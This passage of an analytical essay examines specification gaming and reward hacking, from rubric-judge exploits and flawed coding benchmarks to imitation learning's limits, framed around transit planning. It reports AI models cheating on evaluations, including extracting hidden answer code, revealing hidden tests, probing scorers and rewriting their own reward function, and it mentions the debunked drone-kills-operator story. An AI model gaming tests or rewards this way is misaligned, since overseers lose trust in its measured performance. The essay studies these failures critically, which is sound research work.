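The peak is hard to recognise without paying for a better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest having the model write answers when given the rubric, then comparing how probable those answers are for the model with and without it. The difference shrinks as training teaches the model to write such answers without the rubric. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, but the cheap judge's score kept rising until almost the end of training.

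Another approach is to leave as little as possible to the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on questions about images, where a program can check some criteria, such as whether the answer gives the right time, and a judge has to assess others. An answer that clearly fails an essential criterion gets no reward, however well it does on the rest. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, the trained model scored 4.7 points higher than the untrained model and between 0.8 and 1.7 points higher than models trained by checking only the final answer. The method also reduced the number of wrong answers that earned credit. A transit planner could use it to check a plan's arithmetic, but the judge would still have to decide whether the plan was good.

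Most of these experiments used small models and inexpensive judge models, and the companies that build the strongest models publish little about their own rubrics. The experiments are good evidence that rubric rewards can fail in this way, but they don't show how much of the problem remains in a frontier model after its developers have looked for it.

### Work that a program can check

Automatic checks avoid the judge's opinions but can still measure the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems that developers of language models have used to compare their systems. A proposed fix must pass tests that failed before the change without breaking tests that already passed, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*.

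In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions. These flawed problems made up at least 16% of the benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so many of the remaining failures may have been correct answers. The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training.

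SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark, had similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

These tests were often too strict, whereas the rubric judges were too generous. In an evaluation, a test that rejects good work makes a model look less capable than it is. Training on the same test would reward the model for guessing what the test's author had in mind, which is misspecification again. OpenAI could find the error only because people can run a rejected program and see that it works, which they can't do with a rejected transit plan.

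Automatic checks can also be too easy to get around. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another its intermediate submissions contained code to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how one counts such attempts.

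| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and tasks. In August 2026 METR also reported that OpenAI agents in a security evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked.

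GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is fairly direct evidence that specification gaming extends beyond old video games and small models. The cause of the cheating is less clear. METR thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, and nobody has published the rewards used to train this one. METR was somewhat reassured by how easy the cheating was to see. If future models showed much less of it, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it.

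### Agents attempting open-ended research

Research is closer to transit planning because there is no hidden test to pass. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data starts receiving a different kind of data.

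The researchers gave each question to a Claude Opus 4.8 agent with access to a computer and the internet. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its running costs and additional credit for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all of the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, repairing faulty equipment settings and producing complete papers. But the reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The reviewers found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified and the writing hard to follow. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

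The evidence mostly suggests that the agents did not game their objective. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more convincing. The agents started with attractive claims and gave them up when experiments failed. Some of the researchers' collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result resembles reward hacking. That seems a stretch, since doing so didn't earn the agents a good review from anyone whose judgment mattered.

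The agents also had plenty of information about what was wrong with their drafts. A separate copy of the model reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance. Its last reviews contained many of the human reviewers' objections, mixed in with minor ones. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats in response, but seldom changed the research. They did give too much weight to the most lenient outside review program, which could be a small sign that they were aiming for approval, or just poor judgement.

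The agents also used their time and money poorly. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for running costs, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit. A page limit is easy to specify, so the difficulty of describing good research can't explain that mistake.

Before blaming the goal rather than a lack of ability, Shah and colleagues would ask whether quick tuning, such as a better prompt, could have made the agents succeed. After seeing the agents rush in pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues told them to explore for longer, but it didn't help. They then repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and nearly all the same faults appeared. This wasn't a thorough search for a better prompt, but nobody has yet shown that these agents could have done the research well, so lack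 of ability is the better explanation for now.

The rubric experiments are different because they compare each model with itself before and after training. When the panel judged without a rubric, it preferred the answers Mahmoud and colleagues' model wrote before training to those it wrote afterward. With the rubric in its instructions, the untrained model also scored 0.75 on the medical criteria, higher than the trained model ever scored without seeing those criteria. Training made the answers worse, which a faulty reward can explain and a lack of ability can't.

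No such comparison exists for the research agents, and the study covers only two questions and five runs, including the pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own approaches and may have preferred those. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

They also suggest that AI reviews could provide a training signal for research, since the reviews reliably rejected these papers. But both were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable. A company that trained on such reviews would first need to know that the AI reviewer can recognise a good paper. It would then face the same problem as the designers of medical rubrics, because the agents would learn to write whatever the reviewer rated highly.

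## How much do the examples prove about difficult tasks?

Alignment researchers often cite these failures as a warning about much harder tasks. The strength of that warning depends partly on how closely the examples resemble such tasks. The table shows what a person could have done to prevent or catch ten well-known failures, and whether researchers set out to produce them.

| Example | Could a person demonstrate the task? | Could someone write a better reward? | Could a person judge the result? | Accident or built on purpose? |
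|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat circling for points in CoastRunners | Yes | Yes, by rewarding the finish | Yes | Accident |
| Robot arm flipping a brick | Yes | Yes, and the researchers did | Yes | Accident |
| Simulated hand that only seemed to grasp a ball | Yes, by remote control | Yes, since the simulator knows where the ball is | Yes, from a second camera angle | Accident |
| Tall creatures falling over instead of walking | No, their bodies are too strange | Yes, and Karl Sims did | Yes | Accident |
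| Simulated robot sliding along on hooked legs | Roughly | The fault was in the simulator | Yes | Accident |
| GenProg deleting the correct answers | Yes | Yes, by failing programs when the file is missing | Yes | Accident |
| Eurisko's rule that claimed credit | Partly | Yes, by protecting the slot for credit | Yes | Accident |
| CoinRun agent running past the coin | Yes | The reward was already correct | Yes | Built |
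| Monster Gridworld agent hoarding shields | Yes | The reward was already correct | Yes | Built |
| Agent following a misleading guide | Yes | The reward was already correct | Yes | Accident, then tested on purpose |

Some of these answers are debatable, but people could demonstrate at least seven of the ten tasks, and with a good enough view they could judge the result of every one. Eurisko's task comes closest to being difficult, because Douglas Lenat wanted it to discover concepts that nobody had thought of, but he could still see that the rule was useless.

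This pattern results partly from how people find such cases. A researcher can report that a system gamed its objective only after noticing that the outcome was wrong. If a system learned to design transit networks that impressed planners but served passengers badly, and nobody could tell, nobody would submit the case to a catalogue. The absence of such cases is therefore little reassurance, but it also means that anyone who uses the catalogues as evidence about difficult tasks is extrapolating.

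### The argument from easy tasks to hard ones

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* makes the extrapolation openly. It expects rewards to become harder to specify as systems produce more complex outputs and get better at reward hacking. Its examples of what might follow are hypothetical, such as a system that falsifies data because people reward it for new scientific findings. Krakovna and colleagues also expect the problem to become more challenging as systems become more capable. Written out, the argument has four premises:

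1. Trained systems sometimes exploit a gap between the reward and the designer's intention, even on easy tasks that the designer understands.
2. Rewards for difficult tasks have gaps at least as large.
3. People will use stronger optimisers for difficult tasks, and stronger optimisers exploit such gaps more.
4. People notice these failures later, or not at all, when they don't know what success looks like.

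If all four are true, failures should be at least as common on difficult tasks as on easy ones, and should go uncorrected for longer.

The catalogues support only the claim that such exploitation sometimes happens. The claim about larger gaps rests mostly on general reasoning about proxies and incomplete contracts. That reasoning applies to a transit system but not to an open conjecture whose proof a program can check. The claims about stronger optimisers and late discovery are easier to test by experiment.

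### Do stronger optimisers find more loopholes?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations: highway traffic, a Covid-19 epidemic, blood-sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the faulty rewards and scored them separately on a "true" reward. To make the agents stronger or weaker, they varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and in some cases also varied training length, action precision or observation quality.

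In one traffic simulation, the true reward favoured short journeys but the faulty one favoured a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so it never finished its journey. For example, if one car joins ten on the highway and all eleven slow to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If the car stays stopped on the ramp while the other ten travel at 30, the average is 300/11, or about 27.

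The true reward fell as agents became stronger in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell abruptly at a certain agent size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Extrapolating from smaller agents would not have predicted these drops. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, so a good correlation in early tests is little protection against such a decline.

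Making the networks larger did no harm with the other four rewards. One of these rewarded a plane in Riverraid for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better and also scored more ordinary game points, though some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level. Another of the four, also for Riverraid, put too little weight on smooth movement, and longer training on it did eventually lower the true reward.

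The count of five also depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the blood-sugar simulation, the "faulty" reward was the patient's risk of a dangerous episode, and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger networks gave more insulin, which lowered the risk but cost more than it saved, and many doctors would call that a success. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the researchers counted this as a failure because early restrictions may be politically damaging. These two cases look more like disagreements about values than like the boat going round in circles. Transit planning would have many such disagreements.

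Later results with language models are mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that in one coding environment, visible hacking appeared only in models above a certain scale. When researchers probed these models directly, they found that the models also had some grasp of what the faulty test would accept.

*SpecBench* (2026) suggests the opposite. It compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests of the same software. Models that did better on MMLU, a general knowledge test, tended to have smaller gaps between the two scores, though no model's gap was zero. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones wrote brittle code that failed the hidden tests. Poor engineering can cause a gap, as can exploiting the tests, so some of the improvement probably comes from better programming.

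*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. R1-Zero, which had additional reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often.

These results are compatible if "stronger" means two different things. A model that knows more can better work out what its user wants, which helps when the instructions are incomplete. But more reinforcement learning on an imperfect reward makes a model better at whatever that reward favours. Companies will probably want both more knowledge and more reinforcement learning for difficult tasks. The evidence supports the claim that heavy training on a flawed reward makes hacking worse, but not the broader claim that every gain in ability does.

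### Are failures harder to notice?

Most of the failures in the table were obvious to anyone who looked. For example, anyone could see that the boat was on fire, going the wrong way, and not winning the race. The simulated hand is the exception, because its judges saw it from one angle and approved what looked like a grasp.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a case that would be even harder to spot, in which a customer-service model sends the link for rating its service more often to friendly customers, who are likely to rate it highly. Each conversation may look reasonable. Someone can notice the fault only by comparing many conversations and knowing which customers got the link.

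Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could detect bad agents without access to the true reward. The program measured how differently each agent acted from one that people already trusted in the same situations. They tried three ways of measuring the difference on five sets of agents, and scored each by the probability that it would rate a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one. Guessing would give 50%. The results ranged from 45.2% to 88.9%, and each method fell below 60% on at least one set. Each set had only 10 to 23 agents, and one of the researchers decided which agents were bad.

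The method would also flag an agent that had found a much better strategy, because that agent would act differently from the trusted one too. A larger experiment would not remove this limitation. If a city judged new transit plans by how far they departed from its existing network, it would flag unexpected but excellent plans, comparable to AlphaGo's Move 37, as well as fraudulent ones.

People can penalise the failures they catch, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that this may favour subtler failures, since supervisors will find it hard to tell whether a system has improved or merely stopped doing what they penalise. Charles Ofria's digital organisms, which stopped copying themselves when they received his test inputs, are an early and very simple example. This part of the argument seems sound for tasks that depend on human judgement, but irrelevant to tasks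 with a reliable automatic check.

### A collection of failures gives no rate

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls specification gaming "a very common phenomenon" and cites *Specification Gaming Examples*, the catalogue compiled by Krakovna and others. But the catalogue lists only failures, so it can't show how common they are. Its 62 cases could come from a hundred projects, which would be a failure rate of 62%, or from a hundred thousand, which would be a rate of 0.062%.

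The deliberate experiments have a similar bias. Monster Gridworld's designers knew from the start which failure they wanted, and adjusted the game until they got it. For example, they made the monsters faster than the agent because earlier agents had run away. They also tried many other ideas that never produced a case clear enough to publish. For one of these, they suspected that a model trained to summarise news would invent facts when it summarised essays. It sometimes did, but mostly it just behaved strangely.

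*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a similar argument about research on scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. It criticizes much of this work for being descriptive rather than testing a hypothesis by comparing a treatment with a control. Catalogues of specification gaming have the same weakness, but the experiments by Pan and colleagues do not.

A few studies report how often something went wrong, but none gives the rate in ordinary use. The five failures out of nine came from rewards that the researchers had deliberately made faulty. In a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward function. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that this happened less than 1% of the time in new environments,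 after a training sequence that might never arise naturally. Further training to prevent the behaviour didn't eliminate it. The experiment has shown that models can behave this way, so the review mainly questions whether they would under natural conditions.

One reply is that examples can justify a warning even if we don't know how often the problem occurs. An engineer who has seen a few bridges collapse in high winds can reasonably check the next one without knowing what share of all bridges collapse. Similarly, the examples of specification gaming are a good reason to test for it before using a system on anything important. They don't justify calling it common or predicting that a particular transit system will game its reward.

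### Fixes, and what toy agents didn't know

Researchers fixed many of the catalogued failures within days or weeks of seeing them, so a sceptic might reasonably regard them as ordinary bugs. Popov and colleagues, for example, corrected their reward for grasping and ended up with an arm that stacked bricks reliably. Krakovna has found that people shown a single example usually suggest how to close the loophole, but that this looks less promising as a general approach after they have seen fifty.

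The variety of loopholes is a fair point, but how the researchers found them matters more. They watched the result, saw that it was wrong, and could easily try again. A city could do this for some parts of transit planning. If its simulator let passengers wait forever, someone would probably notice and correct it. But the city could not do the same for a mistake that shows up only after ten years of construction and use. The record of quick repairs is therefore encouraging for tasks with quick feedback, but it provides little evidence about other tasks.

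Another objection is that the agents in the best-known cases had almost no knowledge of the world. The agent steering the boat in CoastRunners had no concept of a race, so it could hardly have inferred that its designers wanted it to finish one. A current language model has that concept and could probably explain the purpose of a race if asked.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests this by adapting AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, for language models. Reward hacking persisted, and the paper attributes it to optimising a proxy with a capable model rather than to particular training choices. The environments are still simple, so this result addresses the concern about the agents' ignorance but not the one about task difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests is better evidence about difficult tasks, because those tests include tasks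 that take skilled people hours.

The old cases can't show that an advanced system will misunderstand what people want, so the objection succeeds against that use of them. But a system can understand a goal without pursuing it, as Barnett grants.

### Two stories that don't belong in the evidence

Some popular examples are poorly documented. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a Roomba vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because its bumper sensors were on the front. The only source for this example is a tweet by the person who says they built it. The events in two other stories probably never happened.

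In the first, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It worked perfectly on photographs the researchers had kept back for testing, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the empty forest pictures on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Eliezer Yudkowsky told this version in 2008 and said he could never find an original source.

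Gwern Branwen looked for a report of the tank experiment and describes the search in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The published versions of the story go back to about 1992 and contradict each other on almost every detail, including the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the network relied on clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. None of them leads to a report of the experiment.

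The tank story probably began with a question from an audience. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk from about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks. He had suggested to the speaker that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen reasonably guesses that the talk may have been about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall. Their 1964 paper mentions no such failure, and a related study from 1962 described processing that removed differences in overall brightness. The Army later classified the project's final reports, so nobody publicly corrected the rumour.

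The underlying problem is real. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an older type of image classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright watermark. But retellings can also distort genuine cases. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to separate wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would spot the fault. A 2017 article presented the result as the network's own mistake.

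The second story dates from May 2023, when Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* (2023) reproduces his account of a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the operator sometimes refused permission to attack, so the drone killed the operator. After further training penalized killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to send orders.

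On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society added a notice to its website saying that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke". The simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson told Full Fact that the service had run no such simulation (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, 2023). Full Fact couldn't verify every simulation the Air Force might have run, but it found no evidence that this one had taken place. Hamilton still maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody would need to run the experiment to see this. He may be right that it was plausible, but a thought experiment isn't evidence that a trained system would behave that way.

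The wider argument loses very little without the tank and drone stories, because documented cases support the same points. In one, agents exploited the alternating order of food and poison. In another, Peter Krcah's jumping creatures found a new trick after he had ruled out the old one. The tank and drone stories also don't involve tasks beyond human ability, since people can spot tanks and an operator can decide when a drone should hold its fire.

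### What would direct evidence look like?

A direct test would use a task whose result the experimenters know and the supervisors don't. For example, the experimenters could build a simulated city and keep its rules secret from a group of real planners. The planners would see each proposed transit network and its first year of operation, then rate it, and a system would train on their ratings. The experimenters would also run every network for forty simulated years and record how well it served its passengers, but they wouldn't use that result in the training.

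If the extrapolation is right, the hidden result should eventually start to fall while the ratings keep rising. This should happen sooner when the system trains harder or the planners see less. If the ratings and the hidden result both kept rising across many such tasks, even under heavy training, the case for worrying about difficult tasks would be much weaker.

The experimenters would also need a second copy of the system, trained on the hidden result itself. If that copy designed good networks and the first one didn't, lack of ability couldn't explain the difference. The experimenters could then check how the planners rated the first system's final plans. High ratings for bad networks would point to misspecification, and low ratings to misgeneralisation.

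To estimate a rate, researchers would have to choose the tasks before seeing any results and publish the results for all of them, including those where nothing went wrong. The people writing the rewards or giving the ratings should also try their best to get them right, unlike Pan and colleagues, who needed faulty rewards to study.

*SpecBench* already has part of this design, because its hidden tests serve as the secret result. But its visible signal comes from a program, not from people struggling to judge something they don't fully understand. Another option is to have supervisors judge long-range forecasts of events that have already happened but that they know nothing about, so nobody would have to wait decades for the answers. The experimenters would have to make sure that the model's training data didn't cover those events.

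Experimenters simulating a city would still have to decide what counts as a good network before they could calculate the hidden result. They could therefore test what happens when supervisors lack time or knowledge, but not what happens when residents disagree about what the network is for, which is one of the difficulties of a real city.

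## How far can copying a demonstrator go?

A city that can't write down what makes a transit network good could instead train a system to do what its best planners do. This is imitation learning, in which a system learns to reproduce the actions in a set of demonstrations. Nobody has to write a reward function, so the system has no score to game. But it can go badly wrong in situations its demonstrators never faced, and even if it copies them perfectly, it will only perform as well as they do.

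### Predicting what the expert would do

The simplest way to copy a demonstrator is behavioural cloning. *Learning from imitation*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, explains it with a self-driving car. Engineers record data from the car's cameras and other sensors while a person drives, along with the person's steering and gear changes. They then train a policy to predict the driver's actions from the sensor data, much as they would train an image classifier to predict labels.

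A demonstration shows both the goal and an acceptable way of reaching it. An agent trained to copy an ordinary CoastRunners player would have headed for the finish line because the player did, and the points in the lagoon would not have affected its training.

The training signal here is how often the policy's action matches the expert's. This is also a proxy, because it treats all mismatches alike. Steering slightly too far left counts as one error both in an empty car park, where it is harmless, and on a mountain road, where it could be fatal.

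### How small errors add up

A driver's mistake changes what the driver sees next, whereas an image classifier's mistake has no effect on the next photograph. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a single mistake may lead a learner into completely unfamiliar situations, and so to more mistakes.

Suppose a task has T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert visits, the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability ε at every step. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake at step t then costs at most T − t + 1, and the chance of it happening at that step is at most ε. Over all the steps, the expected extra cost is at most

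ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, this comes to about 5. If the errors are concentrated in the first steps, where each does the most damage, the cost can be about twice as high. Ross and Bagnell therefore proved a more general bound. If J(π) is the learner's expected total cost and J(π*) the expert's, and ε is the learner's average error rate, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

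With the same numbers, the extra cost is at most 10. For a task ten times as long, the bound is 1,000, which is no better than getting every step wrong. The bound is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues point out that for some problems the cost does grow with the square of T.

They also saw the effect in video games. In Super Tux Kart, a policy learned to copy a person steering a kart around a track floating in space. Its kart kept falling off, and more demonstrations didn't help because the person's laps were all very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., a policy copied a near-perfect planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. When the policy ended up right against an obstacle, it often got stuck.

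### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). They train a first policy on demonstrations, let it act, and ask the expert for the right action in every situation it gets into. They add the answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

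Suppose the learner now disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations it reaches by itself. The bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 1, the extra cost for the same numbers is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 instead of 10. DAgger's own guarantee adds a constant to this, and it depends on how well a single policy can match the expert in all the situations collected.

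The improvement disappears if the expert can't recover. In the worst case, u is as large as T and the bound goes back to 10. A planner who takes over from a bad system can correct a bus timetable within weeks, but a tunnel in the wrong place will stay there for decades.

DAgger can bring a copy closer to its expert, but it also needs that expert to know the right action everywhere the learner might go. This is easy for the kart, since almost anyone can see that it should steer away from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of each action exactly. For a transit network, the expert would have to know how best to continue a half-built system that no sensible planner would have started. Nobody is likely to know that if nobody knows the best design for an ordinary city.

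### The demonstrator's level

Even without drift, copying trains a model only to match its demonstrator. A model that finds useful patterns the demonstrator missed will learn to ignore them, because using them would make its actions less like the demonstrator's. *Learning from imitation* calls this "underachieving".

Adding more demonstrators doesn't remove this limit on its own. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) consider a model that learns from several experts who contribute equally and answer the same range of questions. A perfect copy gives each answer with the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best expert's. If three planners' designs are worth 50, 60 and 70 points on average, the copy's designs are worth 60 on average.

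But a model doesn't have to copy its training data exactly. Its temperature setting controls how often it chooses less likely options, and at a temperature near zero it almost always chooses the most likely one. Suppose that, in some chess position, players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose equally among three bad moves. An exact copy also finds the best move 40% of the time, while a copy at a temperature near zero finds it almost every time. The low temperature works like a vote among the players, which cancels out mistakes that differ from player to player.

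To test whether a model can surpass the players it copies, Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict the next character in records of online chess games, using only games by players rated up to a set level. The models limited to players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when sampled at a very low temperature. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its data.

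Majority voting gives worse results when most people make the same mistake. If 60% of players choose the same bad move and 40% choose the best one, the low-temperature copy will always choose the bad one. Similarly, if most planners underestimate the cost of tunnels, a system that follows the majority will underestimate it too.

### Rankings and a rule for winning

Other learners have surpassed their demonstrators by using information that the demonstrations didn't contain. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method for learning from poor demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. T-REX trains a reward model on the ranking, then trains an agent to maximise the model's scores. In Atari games and simulated robot tasks, the agent often did more than twice as well as the best demonstration.

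T-REX needed both the ranking and practice in the game, and it relied on the trend in the ranking continuing beyond the best attempt. If the attempts show a car travelling one, two and three kilometres before it crashes, an agent can reasonably learn to aim for ten. But if planners rank networks with two, three and four tram lines from worst to best, a system might learn that adding tram lines always makes a network better.

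AlphaGo began by learning to predict strong human players' moves and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. For comparison, they trained a similar network to predict human moves. This network predicted human moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day.

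AlphaGo Zero had an exact rule for who had won, and it could play millions of games under the real rules of Go. Transit planning has no exact rule for success and can't be simulated as accurately as Go.

### Four Minecraft tasks without a reward

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 set tasks in the video game Minecraft that had no reward functions, a deliberate choice according to *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021). An agent had to find a cave, make a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build a pen for two animals of the same kind, or build a house in the style of a village. People judged the agents by comparing pairs of videos, and a rating system turned their choices into scores.

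*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the winning team combined learned parts with hand-written rules. The second-placed team used only imitation and scored almost as well (0.61 against 0.67). The third-placed team tried training a reward model on automatic rankings, which always put human clips above the agent's and the agent's above random play. The reward model predicted these rankings with more than 80% accuracy but didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out. Even at finding a cave, which was meant to be the easiest task, the best agents succeeded far less often than people.

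In 2022 the teams could start from a model that had already learned to play Minecraft from videos. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, give these average scores:

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two human experts | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| Winning team (scripts and learned parts) | 0.73 |
| Second team (copying from similar recorded situations) | 0.13 |
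| Behavioural cloning | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

The scores depend on who took part, so they can't be compared with those from 2021. One difficulty with plain copying is that it can miss rare but important actions. In the waterfall task, a demonstration lasted 84 seconds on average, with 20 actions a second, so pouring the water might be one action in about 1,700. A policy that never poured could still predict nearly all the other actions correctly. The third-placed team gave more weight to such rare actions.

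People had no trouble demonstrating the BASALT tasks. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes almost 14,000 videos in which players succeeded about 95% of the time, counting any attempt that the player ended deliberately as a success. BASALT therefore tests what happens when a reward is hard to write, which is only part of the difficulty of planning a transit system. The winning team's agent had scripts that captured the easily defined part of the task, and it made waterfalls about as often as people did, but judges thought less of its locations and pictures.

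*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returned to the tasks with a system called Mirror. One part is a video model that predicts what a skilled player would see next. The other learns by practice which keys and mouse movements would produce that view. Every action it tries provides a correct example of what that action does, so nobody has to label anything. The video model also replans from wherever the agent ends up, which limits drift.

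| Task | Mirror, no recorded actions | Mirror, with recorded actions | Behavioural cloning | 2022 winner | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 82% | 91% | 27% | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 36% | 45% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| Animal pen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

These figures are success rates by the researchers' own criteria, whereas the competition used human comparisons. The agents' percentages all appear to be multiples of one eleventh, so one more success would probably raise a figure by about nine percentage points. But the zeros for the pen and the house are hard to explain as bad luck. The 91% for the house came from a script written for that task.

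Mirror copies what happens on the screen rather than the expert's button presses, and this can be an advantage. In two Atari games, where an expert program supplied the future frames, Mirror scored 10% and 25% more than the expert. The expert had pressed the fire button when this produced no extra shots, and Mirror left out some of those presses.

Drift was still a problem in a longer task, finding a diamond. After about 140 hours of practice in the game, Mirror could make an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of attempts but had not mined a diamond. Ryu and colleagues explain that its mistakes led to situations human players rarely visit, where the video model planned badly. When they replaced the video model with an expert program that could continue from any position, the agent found diamonds after about 80 hours. Like DAgger, this version needed an expert for the situations the agent's own actions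 led to, and the expert program had learned using rewards.

### What pretraining on human text changes

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, is also imitation, since the model learns to predict the next piece of text that people wrote. The model has an enormous number of demonstrators, none of whom knows everything the group knows. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that a chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally competently. They describe three ways a model that imitates many people can outperform every one of them.

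One way a model can outperform the demonstrators it copies is by averaging out their independent errors, as in the chess experiment. Abreu and colleagues created a fictional world of people, places and occupations, and simulated experts who each knew a random share of the facts and made their own mistakes about the rest. They trained a small language model, GPT-2, on the experts' writing. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero.

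The model can also benefit when people write mostly about what they know. A lawyer is more likely than a cryptographer to answer a legal question, so the typical answer in the data is better than the typical person's would be. In this version of the experiment, each expert specialised and knew no more than a tenth of the facts, but a model could be highly accurate if there were enough experts.

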